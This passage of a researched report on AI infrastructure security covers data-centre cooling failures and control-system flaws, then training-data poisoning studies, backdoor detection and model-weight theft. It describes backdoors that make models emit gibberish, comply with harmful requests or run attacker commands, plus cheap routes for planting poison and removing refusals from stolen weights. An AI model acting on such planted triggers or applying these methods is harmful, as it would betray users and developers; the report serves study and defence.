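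The calculation assumes that all the heat stays in the water. In practice, pipes, racks and the surrounding air absorb some of it, so the water warms more slowly. The water heats faster if the pumps fail, because each chip then heats only the liquid in its own cold plate. A 1 kW chip with 100 grams of water in its cold plate would warm that water by over 2 °C a second.

Operators can gain time by storing more water. Absorbing 100 kW of heat for an hour takes 8.6 tonnes of water if the water warms by 10 °C. A 100 MW site would need 8,600 tonnes, more than three Olympic swimming pools, and pumps with a reliable power supply to circulate it.

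### Shutdown and restart

Chips rarely get hot enough to be destroyed. An accelerator measures its own temperature and throttles (runs more slowly) as it nears its limit, so it draws less power and gives off less heat. The chips in a training run have to wait for one another's results, so a few throttled chips can slow the whole run. If the temperature keeps rising, the hardware switches itself off.

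During an outage in May 2026, Amazon said that servers had shut down automatically when temperatures passed their operating limits, "in order to protect the hardware", according to status messages copied in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Staff can also turn machines off before they get that hot. These protections are good but don't always prevent damage. When a Microsoft data centre in Sydney overheated in 2023, components in some storage machines were "fried", according to iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus*.

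For a training run, the main loss is usually time. Suppose a run uses 10,000 accelerators and saves a checkpoint every hour. On average, a failure comes half an hour after the last save, so the developers lose about 5,000 accelerator-hours of work. If the cooling takes 21.5 hours to recover, as it did at Amazon, the cluster stands idle for 215,000 accelerator-hours. At an assumed price of $3 per accelerator-hour, the lost work is worth $15,000 and the idle time $645,000. Engineers also need time to bring racks back in stages, test them and reload the model.

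Jason Hoffman, an executive at the data centre company Switch, makes the same point about equipment failures in general. He says in allAfrica's *Zimbabwe*, an article about AI power demand, that the main financial loss is the income from idle computing capacity, and that replacing a pump or breaker costs less.

Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) goes further, claiming that even the slightest disruption can have long-term consequences for training. That seems too strong for a single cooling failure, since an outage of 21.5 hours is about 1.4% of the median training time that Clancy and Naugle calculated. Repeated failures would delay training more, and so would losing access to the checkpoints. In Sydney, so many storage machines were down at once that every copy of some customers' data was offline. A developer that kept all its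 checkpoints in a building that failed this way would have to wait for the storage to recover, even with a spare cluster ready elsewhere.

### Accidents at general-purpose data centres

The Sydney failure began on 30 August 2023, when the grid voltage dipped after an electrical storm. The two affected halls had seven chillers, five running and two on standby, an arrangement called N+2 because it has two more units than the load requires. Two minutes after the dip, five chillers failed to restart, according to the timeline in Brent Ozar Unlimited's *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours* (2023). Repeated restart attempts did not stabilise them, and almost three hours after the dip Microsoft decided to shut down both halls.

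Microsoft had three people on site in Sydney, too few to restart the chillers in time. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft blames insufficient staff and faulty chillers for Australia outage* (2023) reports that the company later raised the number to seven and was investigating why its emergency procedures did not cover such an incident. Most database machines were working again by that evening (UTC), but some customers lost service for up to 46 hours, according to Legal IT Insider's *Microsoft says insufficient staff numbers contributed to Azure outage in Sydney*. Part of the delay came after the storage had recovered, when a group of servers hosting over 250,000 databases failed.

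Microsoft's staff had hours to act, compared with 84 seconds in the worked example, probably because ordinary servers produce much less heat relative to the air, water and metal around them. An operator shouldn't expect as much time in a hall full of dense AI racks.

A cooling failure on 28 November 2025 halted trading for more than ten hours at CME Group, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges, even though its data centre never lost power. CME rents space in the data centre, near Chicago, from the operator CyrusOne. CyrusOne said that staff and contractors had not followed the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather, which overloaded the cooling system (Bloomberg, *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says*, 2025).

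The two companies describe the response differently. CyrusOne said it took "extensive and decisive steps" to restore cooling, while CME said the first attempts made the problem worse and caused several chillers to fail. Both have a commercial interest in their version, but the accounts are compatible, because CyrusOne explains how the fault began and CME explains why it grew. CyrusOne has since revised its cold-weather procedures and put more engineers on site. The failure also led Goldman Sachs to pause a planned $1.3 billion bond sale for the company.

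Amazon's failure began at 4:20 pm Pacific time on 7 May 2026, at one data centre in northern Virginia. InfoQ's *Coinbase Postmortem Reveals How a Localized AWS Failure Triggered a Multi-Hour Trading* (2026) summarises an account by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which says that several cooling units failed at the same moment. Amazon moved traffic for most of its services to other buildings within 46 minutes. It restored cooling to its earlier level at 1:50 pm the next day, but some machines were still out of action that evening. Amazon did not explain in its messages why the units failed together.

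Coinbase lost nearly all trading for several hours, even though other Amazon sites in the region were working. The software that matches its buyers with sellers depended too heavily on the affected zone, and failures in its messaging systems then slowed the recovery. As with the strikes in the Gulf, the design of the customer's own systems affected how much it lost.

Spare chillers protect a site well when units fail independently, but much less when one cause disables several, such as a voltage dip or a procedure that staff skip on every tower. According to the title of *'N+2' data centre cooling outage causes chaos in futures market* (de Wet, 2025), CyrusOne's site also had an N+2 design. Slides from Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025), an American research centre, describe a clearer case, in which one failure in the backup power supply stopped all three sets of chillers and water pumps.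 Staff began switching off computers to reduce the heat. When the laboratory prepared the slides, it did not yet know why all three sets had stopped.

### Failures at AI sites

Failures at sites built for AI are documented in less detail. In early 2026, winter weather disrupted liquid-cooling equipment for several days in Abilene, Texas, where the developer Crusoe is building a large campus for Oracle and OpenAI. Tom's Hardware reports that the outage took several buildings offline, but that only two of the eight were running training and inference, so probably no more than two working AI buildings stopped. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* adds that the outage damaged relations between OpenAI and Crusoe. These press accounts are weaker evidence than the statements from Microsoft, CyrusOne and Amazon.

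CoreWeave, a company that rents out accelerators, had two cooling failures at one site within a week, both recorded on the status tracker outages.live (*CoreWeave*, 2026). On 20 November 2026 the company announced a cooling problem in part of the site and said it had powered down some computers to reduce heat. It also had reports of disrupted storage. It later reported that the incident was resolved after 17 hours and 39 minutes. On 26 November a new cooling fault hit liquid-cooled GPU machines in one hall. The site had also had a power incident from 22 October to 3 November.

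CoreWeave's first notices on the two cooling faults gave no cause, so it is unclear whether the faults are connected. Wear is one possible explanation for repeated faults at an AI site. Malik reports in *AI data centres' volatile power demand strains equipment, threatens grids* that rapid power swings at AI data centres are making batteries, generators and cooling systems wear out far sooner than expected. Almost all of the more than three dozen power specialists Malik interviewed said the strain was evident.

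None of these failures is a confirmed attack. The known causes are a voltage dip, a skipped procedure and cold weather. Amazon and CoreWeave said less about causes, but their status messages do not mention an intruder. Bloomberg Government's article, published in April 2026 after the first Gulf strikes, describes cooling controls as a neglected weak point but gives no example of a confirmed attack on an AI data centre's cooling.

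### Weaknesses in building controls

Researchers have shown that an attack on a data centre's cooling is technically plausible. In June 2026 the security company Claroty published flaws that its research group, Team82, found in two widely used products: a Trane controller that manages heating, ventilation and chillers, and a Vertiv network card for uninterruptible power supplies, the battery units that keep equipment running when the grid fails. According to Facilities Dive, the flaws could let attackers without login details disrupt cooling and power, causing outages or damaging hardware.

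Security specialists score flaws from 0 to 10 and call anything from 9 upwards critical. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, gives one of the Vertiv flaws a score of 9.3. For the Trane controller, MITRE's *CVE-2026-28252* records a flaw with a score of 9.2, and *CVE-2026-28255* records one with a score of 8.2. Vertiv released updates for its cards. Trane released an update for the critical flaw and fixed the other by making its cloud service more secure. The Vertiv flaw has a 2025 identifier, so Vertiv's customers probably had the update long before the publicity.

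A score measures how serious a flaw is in general. It doesn't show whether anyone has used the flaw, how many data centres have installed the update or what would happen in a particular building. The headline of TechRadar's *A single cyber incident can lead to physical disruption* claims that hackers are targeting this equipment, but the article relies on Claroty's research, and the manufacturers fixed the flaws before Claroty published them.

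Claroty also sells protection for industrial equipment, so it benefits if customers take the danger seriously. Zaltzman, a Claroty researcher, writes in the summary of a talk on the research that an attack on the cooling controller could cause "proper meltdowns to the entire data center". The accidents suggest a less dramatic result. Amazon lost enough cooling that whole racks of servers shut down to protect themselves. An attacker who stopped the chillers would probably cause the same kind of long and expensive outage. Lasting damage across a site would require the servers' own protection to fail as well, or an attack on other equipment such as the power supply.

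### Defences

Operators can keep a data centre's control systems on a separate network from its office computers. If the networks are properly separated, an intruder who breaks into an office computer can't go directly from there to the chiller controls. CISA also advises operators to limit the exposure of control equipment and make sure nobody can reach it from the internet. Complete separation is difficult because operators want to monitor temperatures remotely and suppliers want data from their machines. Where data only has to leave the site, operators can use a link whose hardware can only send signals outward.

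Suppliers' access also needs limits. Cooling companies increasingly sell monitoring and maintenance along with equipment, and Vertiv's new partnerships include a platform that continuously monitors its customers' cooling systems. The flaw that Trane fixed in its cloud service shows that a data centre's security can depend on computers its operator doesn't control. Operators can give each supplier a separate account with access only to the equipment it maintains, open the connection only for agreed work and record what the supplier does. These limits can slow repairs, so staff need a way to give a supplier access quickly in an emergency.

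An independent safety cut-out is a switch with its own sensor that acts without instructions from the main controller. It matters most when an attacker shows operators false readings, as the Stuxnet code did at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. A server that measures the temperature of its own chips will still shut down if they overheat, even if the control-room screen shows normal temperatures. The cut-out protects the hardware but can't keep the service running.

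Newer cooling equipment makes this independence harder to judge. CoreWeave has developed a valve assembly for each Vera Rubin rack that monitors flow, temperature, pressure and leaks. Its software can isolate one rack or shut it down without affecting neighbouring racks, which should stop a leak from taking down the whole hall. However, an intruder who controlled the software might be able to close valves that should stay open. The emergency shutdown is a strong defence against intruders only if it works without that software.

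Trained staff can run chillers and pumps by hand if the control system fails or an intruder takes it over. The operator needs enough people on site, as the Sydney outage showed. They also need to know what to do, since CME said the first repair attempts made its outage worse. In AI halls, automatic systems have to handle the first minutes because nobody can walk to a chiller and restart it in 84 seconds. Staff can then shorten the outage.

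The customer also needs to practise moving its work to another site. Bloomberg Government reports that companies have had few real opportunities to do this. CME had a backup data centre near New York and a plan for switching to it, but decided not to because it expected a short outage, based on the information it had. An attacker who disguised sabotage as a minor fault could encourage the same decision. A customer can reduce this risk by setting a time limit in advance and moving once it passes, however soon the operator expects to recover.

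## The 250-document experiment and the poisoning of training data

Unlike drone strikes and cooling failures, which stop computers from running, data poisoning changes what the model learns. The attacker places material where developers will collect it, and the developers then train the model on it. Backups don't help, because every copy of the weights contains the same flaw, as does every checkpoint saved after the model learned it.

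The best-known experiment on the subject, published in October 2025, was a joint project of the AI developer Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British AI research centre. The researchers found that 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of very different sizes.

### How text becomes behaviour

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Each time the training program adjusts the weights, it makes the tokens that came next in the training text slightly more probable in similar contexts. A single adjustment makes little difference, but the adjustments add up when the same association appears many times. This is how a model learns that "Paris" tends to follow "the capital of France is". It learns a planted association in the same way, because the calculation does not depend on who wrote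 a passage or why.

An attacker may want to make a model worse at everything, for example by filling its training data with scrambled text. Another may want to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A third may want to spread a false claim by making the model repeat it to anyone who asks.

These aims face different amounts of competition from clean data. To do general damage, the poison has to disturb what the model learned from the rest of its data. A false claim competes with whatever else the data contain on the subject. A backdoor with a rare trigger has almost no competition, because clean pages rarely contain the trigger and so training on them does little to weaken the association.

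### The October 2025 experiment

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers in a model's weights). They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found makes good use of a given amount of computing. The smallest model therefore trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion.

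The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. They trained each of the 24 resulting combinations three times from different random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

The planted behaviour was harmless. The model was supposed to produce gibberish when the trigger phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise. Anthropic explains that the team chose this behaviour because it is easy to measure and they could test for it right after the model's main training. Many other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, can only be measured reliably after further training for the task.

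The measure of success was perplexity, which shows how improbable a piece of text is. For a text of N tokens, in which pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token, it is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because by that point the text was noticeably degraded.

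The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250. By the end of training with 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every size. Anthropic's chart shows an increase of about 240 for the 600-million-parameter model and roughly 400 to 500 for the larger ones. With 500 documents, the increases for the four sizes were much closer together, between about 355 and 460.

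The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total, so their share of the training data shrank as the amount of clean data grew. Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. The last column of the table shows how many documents of the same average length would make up 0.1%.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
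|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

In the experiment, 250 documents worked for both the smallest and the largest model. Under the old assumption, an attacker would need about 22 times as many for the largest. Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution of the poisoned documents.

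They also ran smaller experiments to check whether the number of poisoned samples determined success. In one, they resumed training Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had been trained on. Packing many of these samples into the same batch made each one less effective, possibly because the model was then adjusted fewer separate times.

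They found much the same in fine-tuning, the shorter training on selected examples that turns a raw model into an assistant. Here the backdoor made Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests. The researchers fitted a formula to the results, in which n is the size of the fine-tuning dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

According to this formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The number needed grows very slowly with the size of the dataset, which is why the paper's title includes "near-constant". Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same results.

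### Whether the result makes sabotage cheap

Hendrycks and colleagues list tampering with training data as one way a state could covertly set back a rival's AI project. The experiment can look like evidence that such sabotage is cheap, since 250 documents cost almost nothing to write.

The experiment is weak evidence that poisoning could make a rival's model less capable, because the attack was designed not to affect the model's ordinary performance. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote normal text. Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoored Pythia model on eight standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and every score was within one percentage point of the clean model's.

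General damage appears to follow a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained poisoned and clean models side by side and measured how much worse the poisoned ones did on clean text. They write the relative increase in perplexity as Δ and the share of poison as ε, and find that

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where C and a are constants fitted to the results. In the simplest theory a would be 2. Training takes a model to the bottom of a valley, where the ground is nearly flat, so a small push sideways raises it only by the square of the distance. The measured exponent was not a whole number, and Halder and colleagues looked for an explanation in rare, extreme examples, which carry useful information but also make it hard to limit the influence of poison.

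They exactly solved a simplified model of this kind, in which a number q greater than 1 describes how rare the extreme examples are. If the amount of data grows in proportion to the size of the problem, the exponent is q/(q+2). If data are plentiful compared with the size of the problem, the exponent is 2 − 2/q. With q = 4, for instance, the exponents are about 0.67 and 1.5.

The share of poison in the 250-document experiment fell by a factor of about 22 from the smallest model to the largest. If general damage followed the formula with C and a unchanged, the damage would fall by a factor of about 8 with the lower exponent and about 100 with the higher one. Doing the same general damage to a larger model would therefore take more documents, whereas the backdoor needed no more.

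These factors are only illustrations. Halder and colleagues found that both constants change with model size and training stage. They also used larger shares of poisoned data than backdoor researchers do, so their formula may not hold at 0.00016%.

A gibberish backdoor could still disrupt a model in use. Anthropic suggests that an attacker could put the trigger on particular websites, so that a model produces gibberish whenever it retrieves a page from them. This would inconvenience the developer's customers but would hardly slow its research.

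More complex behaviour may require more poisoned documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that producing gibberish is much simpler than stealing data, and that the largest model in the experiment was far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The pretraining experiments published in 2026 and described below do not settle whether it holds for larger models, because their largest model has only 4 billion parameters.

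### Whether poison survives later training

After a model's main training, called pretraining, developers put it through post-training before releasing it. Post-training includes fine-tuning on good answers and further rounds that reward helpful and safe behaviour. A backdoor planted in pretraining affects users only if it survives post-training.

Souly and colleagues cut the success rate of their language-switching backdoor in Pythia models almost to zero by fine-tuning the models to answer German questions in English. They also tried this on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that they had poisoned during fine-tuning, and 100 such examples cut the success rate to below 30%. The test rather favoured the defender, because the new examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a real developer would not know which behaviour to train against.

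Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used entirely clean post-training to turn the models into agents, which can act on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker.

The poisoning survived. When the trigger was a kind of text that could occur naturally in the victim's own work, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of test prompts for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. With a rare string that the attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it, the rates were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. At the largest size, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean model, so ordinary testing would not have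 revealed the problem.

Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times, and the 92.7% is the share of prompts for which the agent issued the command at least once. It doesn't mean that the agent obeyed the trigger nine times out of ten. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would produce the same figure. That rate is still dangerous for an agent that works all day.

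The amount of poison was also much larger than in the 2025 experiment. A 0.1% share of 100 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as in the 250 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller shares, down to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, close to the 2025 amount. At that smallest share, the largest model's success rate stayed above zero, a far weaker result than 92.7%. So the study shows that a harmful backdoor can survive clean post-training, but not that 250 documents would reliably plant one.

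False claims seem to fade more easily. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped. A clean model with 1.3 billion parameters did so 52.5% of the time. Poisoning 0.001% of the tokens raised this to 63.7%, and poisoning 0.1% raised it to 71.5%.

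Fine-tuning on clean conversations removed most of this effect. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the preference of the 1.3-billion-parameter model was then only 2.6 percentage points above that of a clean model. The smallest model (65 million parameters) kept about 40% of the original shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

Larger models therefore kept more of Hu and colleagues' backdoor but less of Graf and colleagues' bias, possibly because clean conversations affect how a model answers all ordinary questions, including those about cars. These conversations never contain the trigger, so they do not affect the backdoor. The studies also used different models, data and fine-tuning, which could also explain the contrast.

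### How poison could reach a training set

In the experiments, the researchers put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves. A real attacker would have to get them in from outside, and Anthropic thinks this is a greater obstacle than the number of documents needed. It notes that an attacker who could guarantee that developers would include one poisoned page could make that page longer.

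Nicholas Carlini and co-authors studied this obstacle in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023). Some large datasets are lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the contents separately. If the owner of an address lets it expire, someone else can buy it and change what later developers receive. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) estimates that it would cost roughly $60 to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its approximately 400 million captioned images.

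Carlini and colleagues also examined Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. According to Souly and colleagues, Carlini's team estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public dataset for training language models. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in the newer Dolma 3, so the same attack would probably reach a smaller share of that dataset, although the 0.067% is a share of documents and the 0.27% is a share of tokens.

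The team notified the maintainers of the affected datasets and recommended inexpensive defences, including hashes. The study also influenced later research. Souly and colleagues cite it as evidence that poisoning web data is practical, and Graf and colleagues set out to test whether poison could come from ordinary websites as well as a few known sources.

Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that text posted in a website's comment section would end up in a training set. They did this by simulation, without posting anything on real sites. Of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, 3.4% had comments. When they inserted test comments, 71.9% survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters for format, language and quality. The overall probability is the product of the three:

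0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's entire share of Dolma 3. The comparison is correct, but it assumes that one attacker manages to post on every page with a comment section. Many sites would block automated posting, and they acknowledge that such defences could make their estimate too high.

They then combine their estimate with the 250-document result and conclude that an attacker would have to attempt between 100,000 and a million pages to plant a backdoor. However, the test comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in the 2025 experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. It is unknown whether 250 short comments would have the same effect.

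Much less evidence comes from outside the laboratory. To prove a real case, an investigator would have to show that somebody published material to influence models, that developers trained on it and that a model behaves differently as a result. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian stories in many languages. Because the sites have few human readers for the amount they publish, some researchers suspect that they are aimed at AI systems.

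Chatbots have repeated some of the network's claims, but this doesn't show that the sites changed any model's weights, because many chatbots search the web while they answer and may have found the pages then. Tracing poisoned data to its author after an incident is even harder than showing that it changed a model.

### Protecting the training data

Provenance records state where each piece of data came from, when the developer collected it and what happened to it afterwards. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping them along with an AI bill of materials, a list of all the data, models and software that went into a system. A developer who learns of a bad source can use these records to find everything that came from it and work out which models trained on it, although the records don't reveal whether a document is poisoned.

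A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Even a small change to the file produces a different hash. If the curators of a dataset publish a hash for every image, a developer can check each download and discard any that has changed, which would defeat an attacker who buys expired addresses. Hashes cannot reveal poison that was already there when the curators computed them, and a developer who relies on them will also discard files whose owners changed them for innocent reasons.

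Filtering is harder because poisoned documents are rare. Suppose the 260 billion tokens in the largest 2025 run came from 260 million documents, and a filter caught every poisoned one but wrongly flagged 0.1% of the clean ones. It would flag about 260,000 documents, of which 250 would be poisoned. Checking them all by hand would be difficult, but the developer could discard them all and lose only about 0.1% of the data.

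A filter could also work without catching every poisoned document. Since 100 documents failed to plant the backdoor in the 2025 experiment, a filter that removed 150 of the 250 would probably have prevented it. The attacker could respond by publishing more documents, so the filter would make the attack harder but not impossible.

Poison that reads like ordinary writing is the hardest to filter. Some of Hu and colleagues' documents looked like normal technical text, without the odd formatting that a simple filter could search for. Graf and colleagues suggest also using information about the source. A developer could treat comments separately from a page's main text, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and compare copies of a page from different dates to see what visitors have added.

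Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that this rewriting removed the signal from gibberish poison like that in the 2025 experiment, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims kept their meaning.

Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker must commit to the poisoned material first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the finished model. This is true only if the defender knows roughly what to look for. A developer who discovers poison after training may also have to retrain the model from scratch, which for a large model means weeks or months on a cluster. None of these measures applies to an insider who tampers with the training code and needs no poisoned documents.

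### Testing the finished model

Ordinary tests miss backdoors because the tests don't contain the trigger, and a tester cannot try every possible phrase. Researchers have therefore looked for traces that a backdoor leaves inside a model.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on three such traces. A backdoored model tends to process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt and to reproduce fragments of the poisoned examples it trained on. It also often responds to incomplete versions of the trigger, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase. The scanner extracts memorised text from the model, picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them as possible triggers.

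Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is a good detection rate, but 13 clean models is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of correctly clearing all 13.

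Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner also has limits. It needs the model's files, so customers who can reach a model only over the internet can't scan it. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and is less reliable when the response can take many forms, as insecure code can.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes another method. It found phrases similar to the trigger when applied to a 7-billion-parameter model with a known backdoor. None of the phrases activated the backdoor, but they could still help an investigator decide where to search next.

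*LLM Forensics* (2026) examines the internal activity of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that have a backdoor for switching their language. The researchers could separate prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly. Some of the features that detected the trigger did not control the behaviour, but switching off certain others suppressed the language switch. The researchers knew the triggers in advance, so the work helps more with understanding or disabling a backdoor than with finding an unknown one.

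Testers have to examine an agent's actions as well as its answers. *SilentCall* (2026) studies backdoors that make an agent secretly use a tool while giving the user its usual reply. Testers who compared only the replies would miss this, but they could detect it by logging every tool the agent used.

Operators can also limit what an undetected backdoor could do. Thapa and colleagues recommend restricting an AI system's permissions, isolating it from other systems and requiring human approval for important actions. An agent with a backdoor like the one in Hu and colleagues' study could still try to run the attacker's command, but these measures might stop it, and the failed attempt would give the operator a reason to investigate.

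## How model weights could be stolen, and what has been stolen so far

A model thief wants a copy that behaves exactly like the original, unlike a data poisoner, who wants to change the model's behavior. The obvious target is the model weights, which can fit on one or two hard drives even though training may occupy a huge cluster for weeks.

### What a thief gains and still lacks

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights gets the trained model without paying for the computing, the data or earlier failed experiments.

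The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. A developer can block dangerous requests on its own servers and ban customers who keep making them. The thief can run the model without those safeguards and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

Besides the weights, RAND names only two things a thief needs: the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. The architecture is the number and arrangement of the model's layers, which the thief might work out from the weights. A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte (1,000 gigabytes). An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the thief would need at least 13 of these chips to hold the model, and a few more for working memory. At about 1.5 kW per chip, they would draw some 20 kW. Many companies could rent that much hardware, though serving millions of users would take a large cluster.

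RAND's list is short because it covers only misuse of the finished model. A thief who wants to run the model efficiently also needs software that divides it among the chips, and engineers who can get that software working. Building a better model takes training data, training code and experienced researchers, none of which come with the weights. The stolen copy therefore loses value as the victim releases newer models.

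This last point would be weaker for a model that could do AI research, because the thief could use the model to develop its successor. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives a laboratory close to fully automating its research as a primary case for the strictest protection.

### Four kinds of loss

AI technology can be taken in four ways, only one of which gives the taker the whole model. News reports often describe any of the four as a stolen model.

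| Loss | What the taker gets | Access the taker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Copied weights | The complete model | The files |
| Partial recovery through queries | Some of the weights or facts about the architecture | The public service |
| Distillation | Another model with some of the same abilities | The public service, on a large scale |
| Stolen trade secrets | Designs, code or methods | Staff accounts, documents or people |

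#### Copied weights

According to RAND, at least one leading model, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly by 2024. The first was Meta's LLaMA. Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for them in early 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the files publicly online. The second was a model from the French developer Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed in January 2024 that an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

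These leaks show that nobody can recall weights once they are public. They are poor evidence about hackers, because in both cases the developer had chosen to share the files with outsiders. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an intruder copying the weights of a leading closed model, but this is only mildly reassuring. RAND notes that the most persistent intruders usually go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said most of the top state operations they knew of had never become public.

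#### Partial recovery through queries

Smith and Ingram use the term model extraction for attempts to reproduce a model's behaviour or parameters, or to recover its training data. Researchers have long been able to recover simple models exactly. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2016 study that did so for a basic classifier using only its public interface. It also cites 2024 work in which Nicholas Carlini and other researchers recovered the exact final layer of older language models that OpenAI was still offering to customers.

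The final layer uses h × v weights to convert a list of h internal numbers into a score for each of the v tokens in the model's vocabulary. This step is a plain multiplication, so a model's answers reveal a good deal about the layer. Earlier layers are much harder to reconstruct because they combine numbers in more complicated ways.

In a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, a hidden dimension (h) of 10,000 and a vocabulary (v) of 100,000 tokens, the final layer would contain a billion weights. That is 0.1% of the total, too little to run the model. The result matters because it shows that a public service can leak exact parameters without a break-in, and because competitors can learn something about the model's size from h.

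#### Distillation

A developer distils a model by collecting its answers to many questions and training another model to give similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model when the competitor's terms of service forbid it.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month in a memo to a US congressional committee.

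Only the accusers have the account records, so the public has to take the attribution largely on trust. The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the resulting models gained. Brown and colleagues observe that distilled models typically perform significantly worse than the originals, but a developer that already has a good model may want only examples of a particular skill, such as programming.

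If the average exchange contained 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would total about 16 billion tokens, or roughly 64 GB of text. That is far less data than the weights of a large model, and all of it would leave as ordinary replies to customers, so better protection for the weight files would not have prevented its collection. RAND's measures against this kind of collection include limiting how many requests a customer can make with the same credentials.

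#### Stolen trade secrets

The best-proven case is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer whom a federal jury convicted of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Prosecutors had charged him in 2024 with copying confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while he was secretly involved with companies in China. The files were not model weights, but they could help a competitor build a better cluster.

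In early 2023, an intruder stole information from an online forum where OpenAI staff discussed their technology. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, the intruder is not believed to have reached training data, algorithms or customer data. OpenAI told its staff and board, but not the public.

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), adds that OpenAI did not notify the authorities either, because it judged that the intruder was acting alone. IAPS calls the breach significant and says most AI companies have no duty to report such incidents. The public record therefore depends heavily on what companies disclose.

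### RAND's classes, ranks and levels

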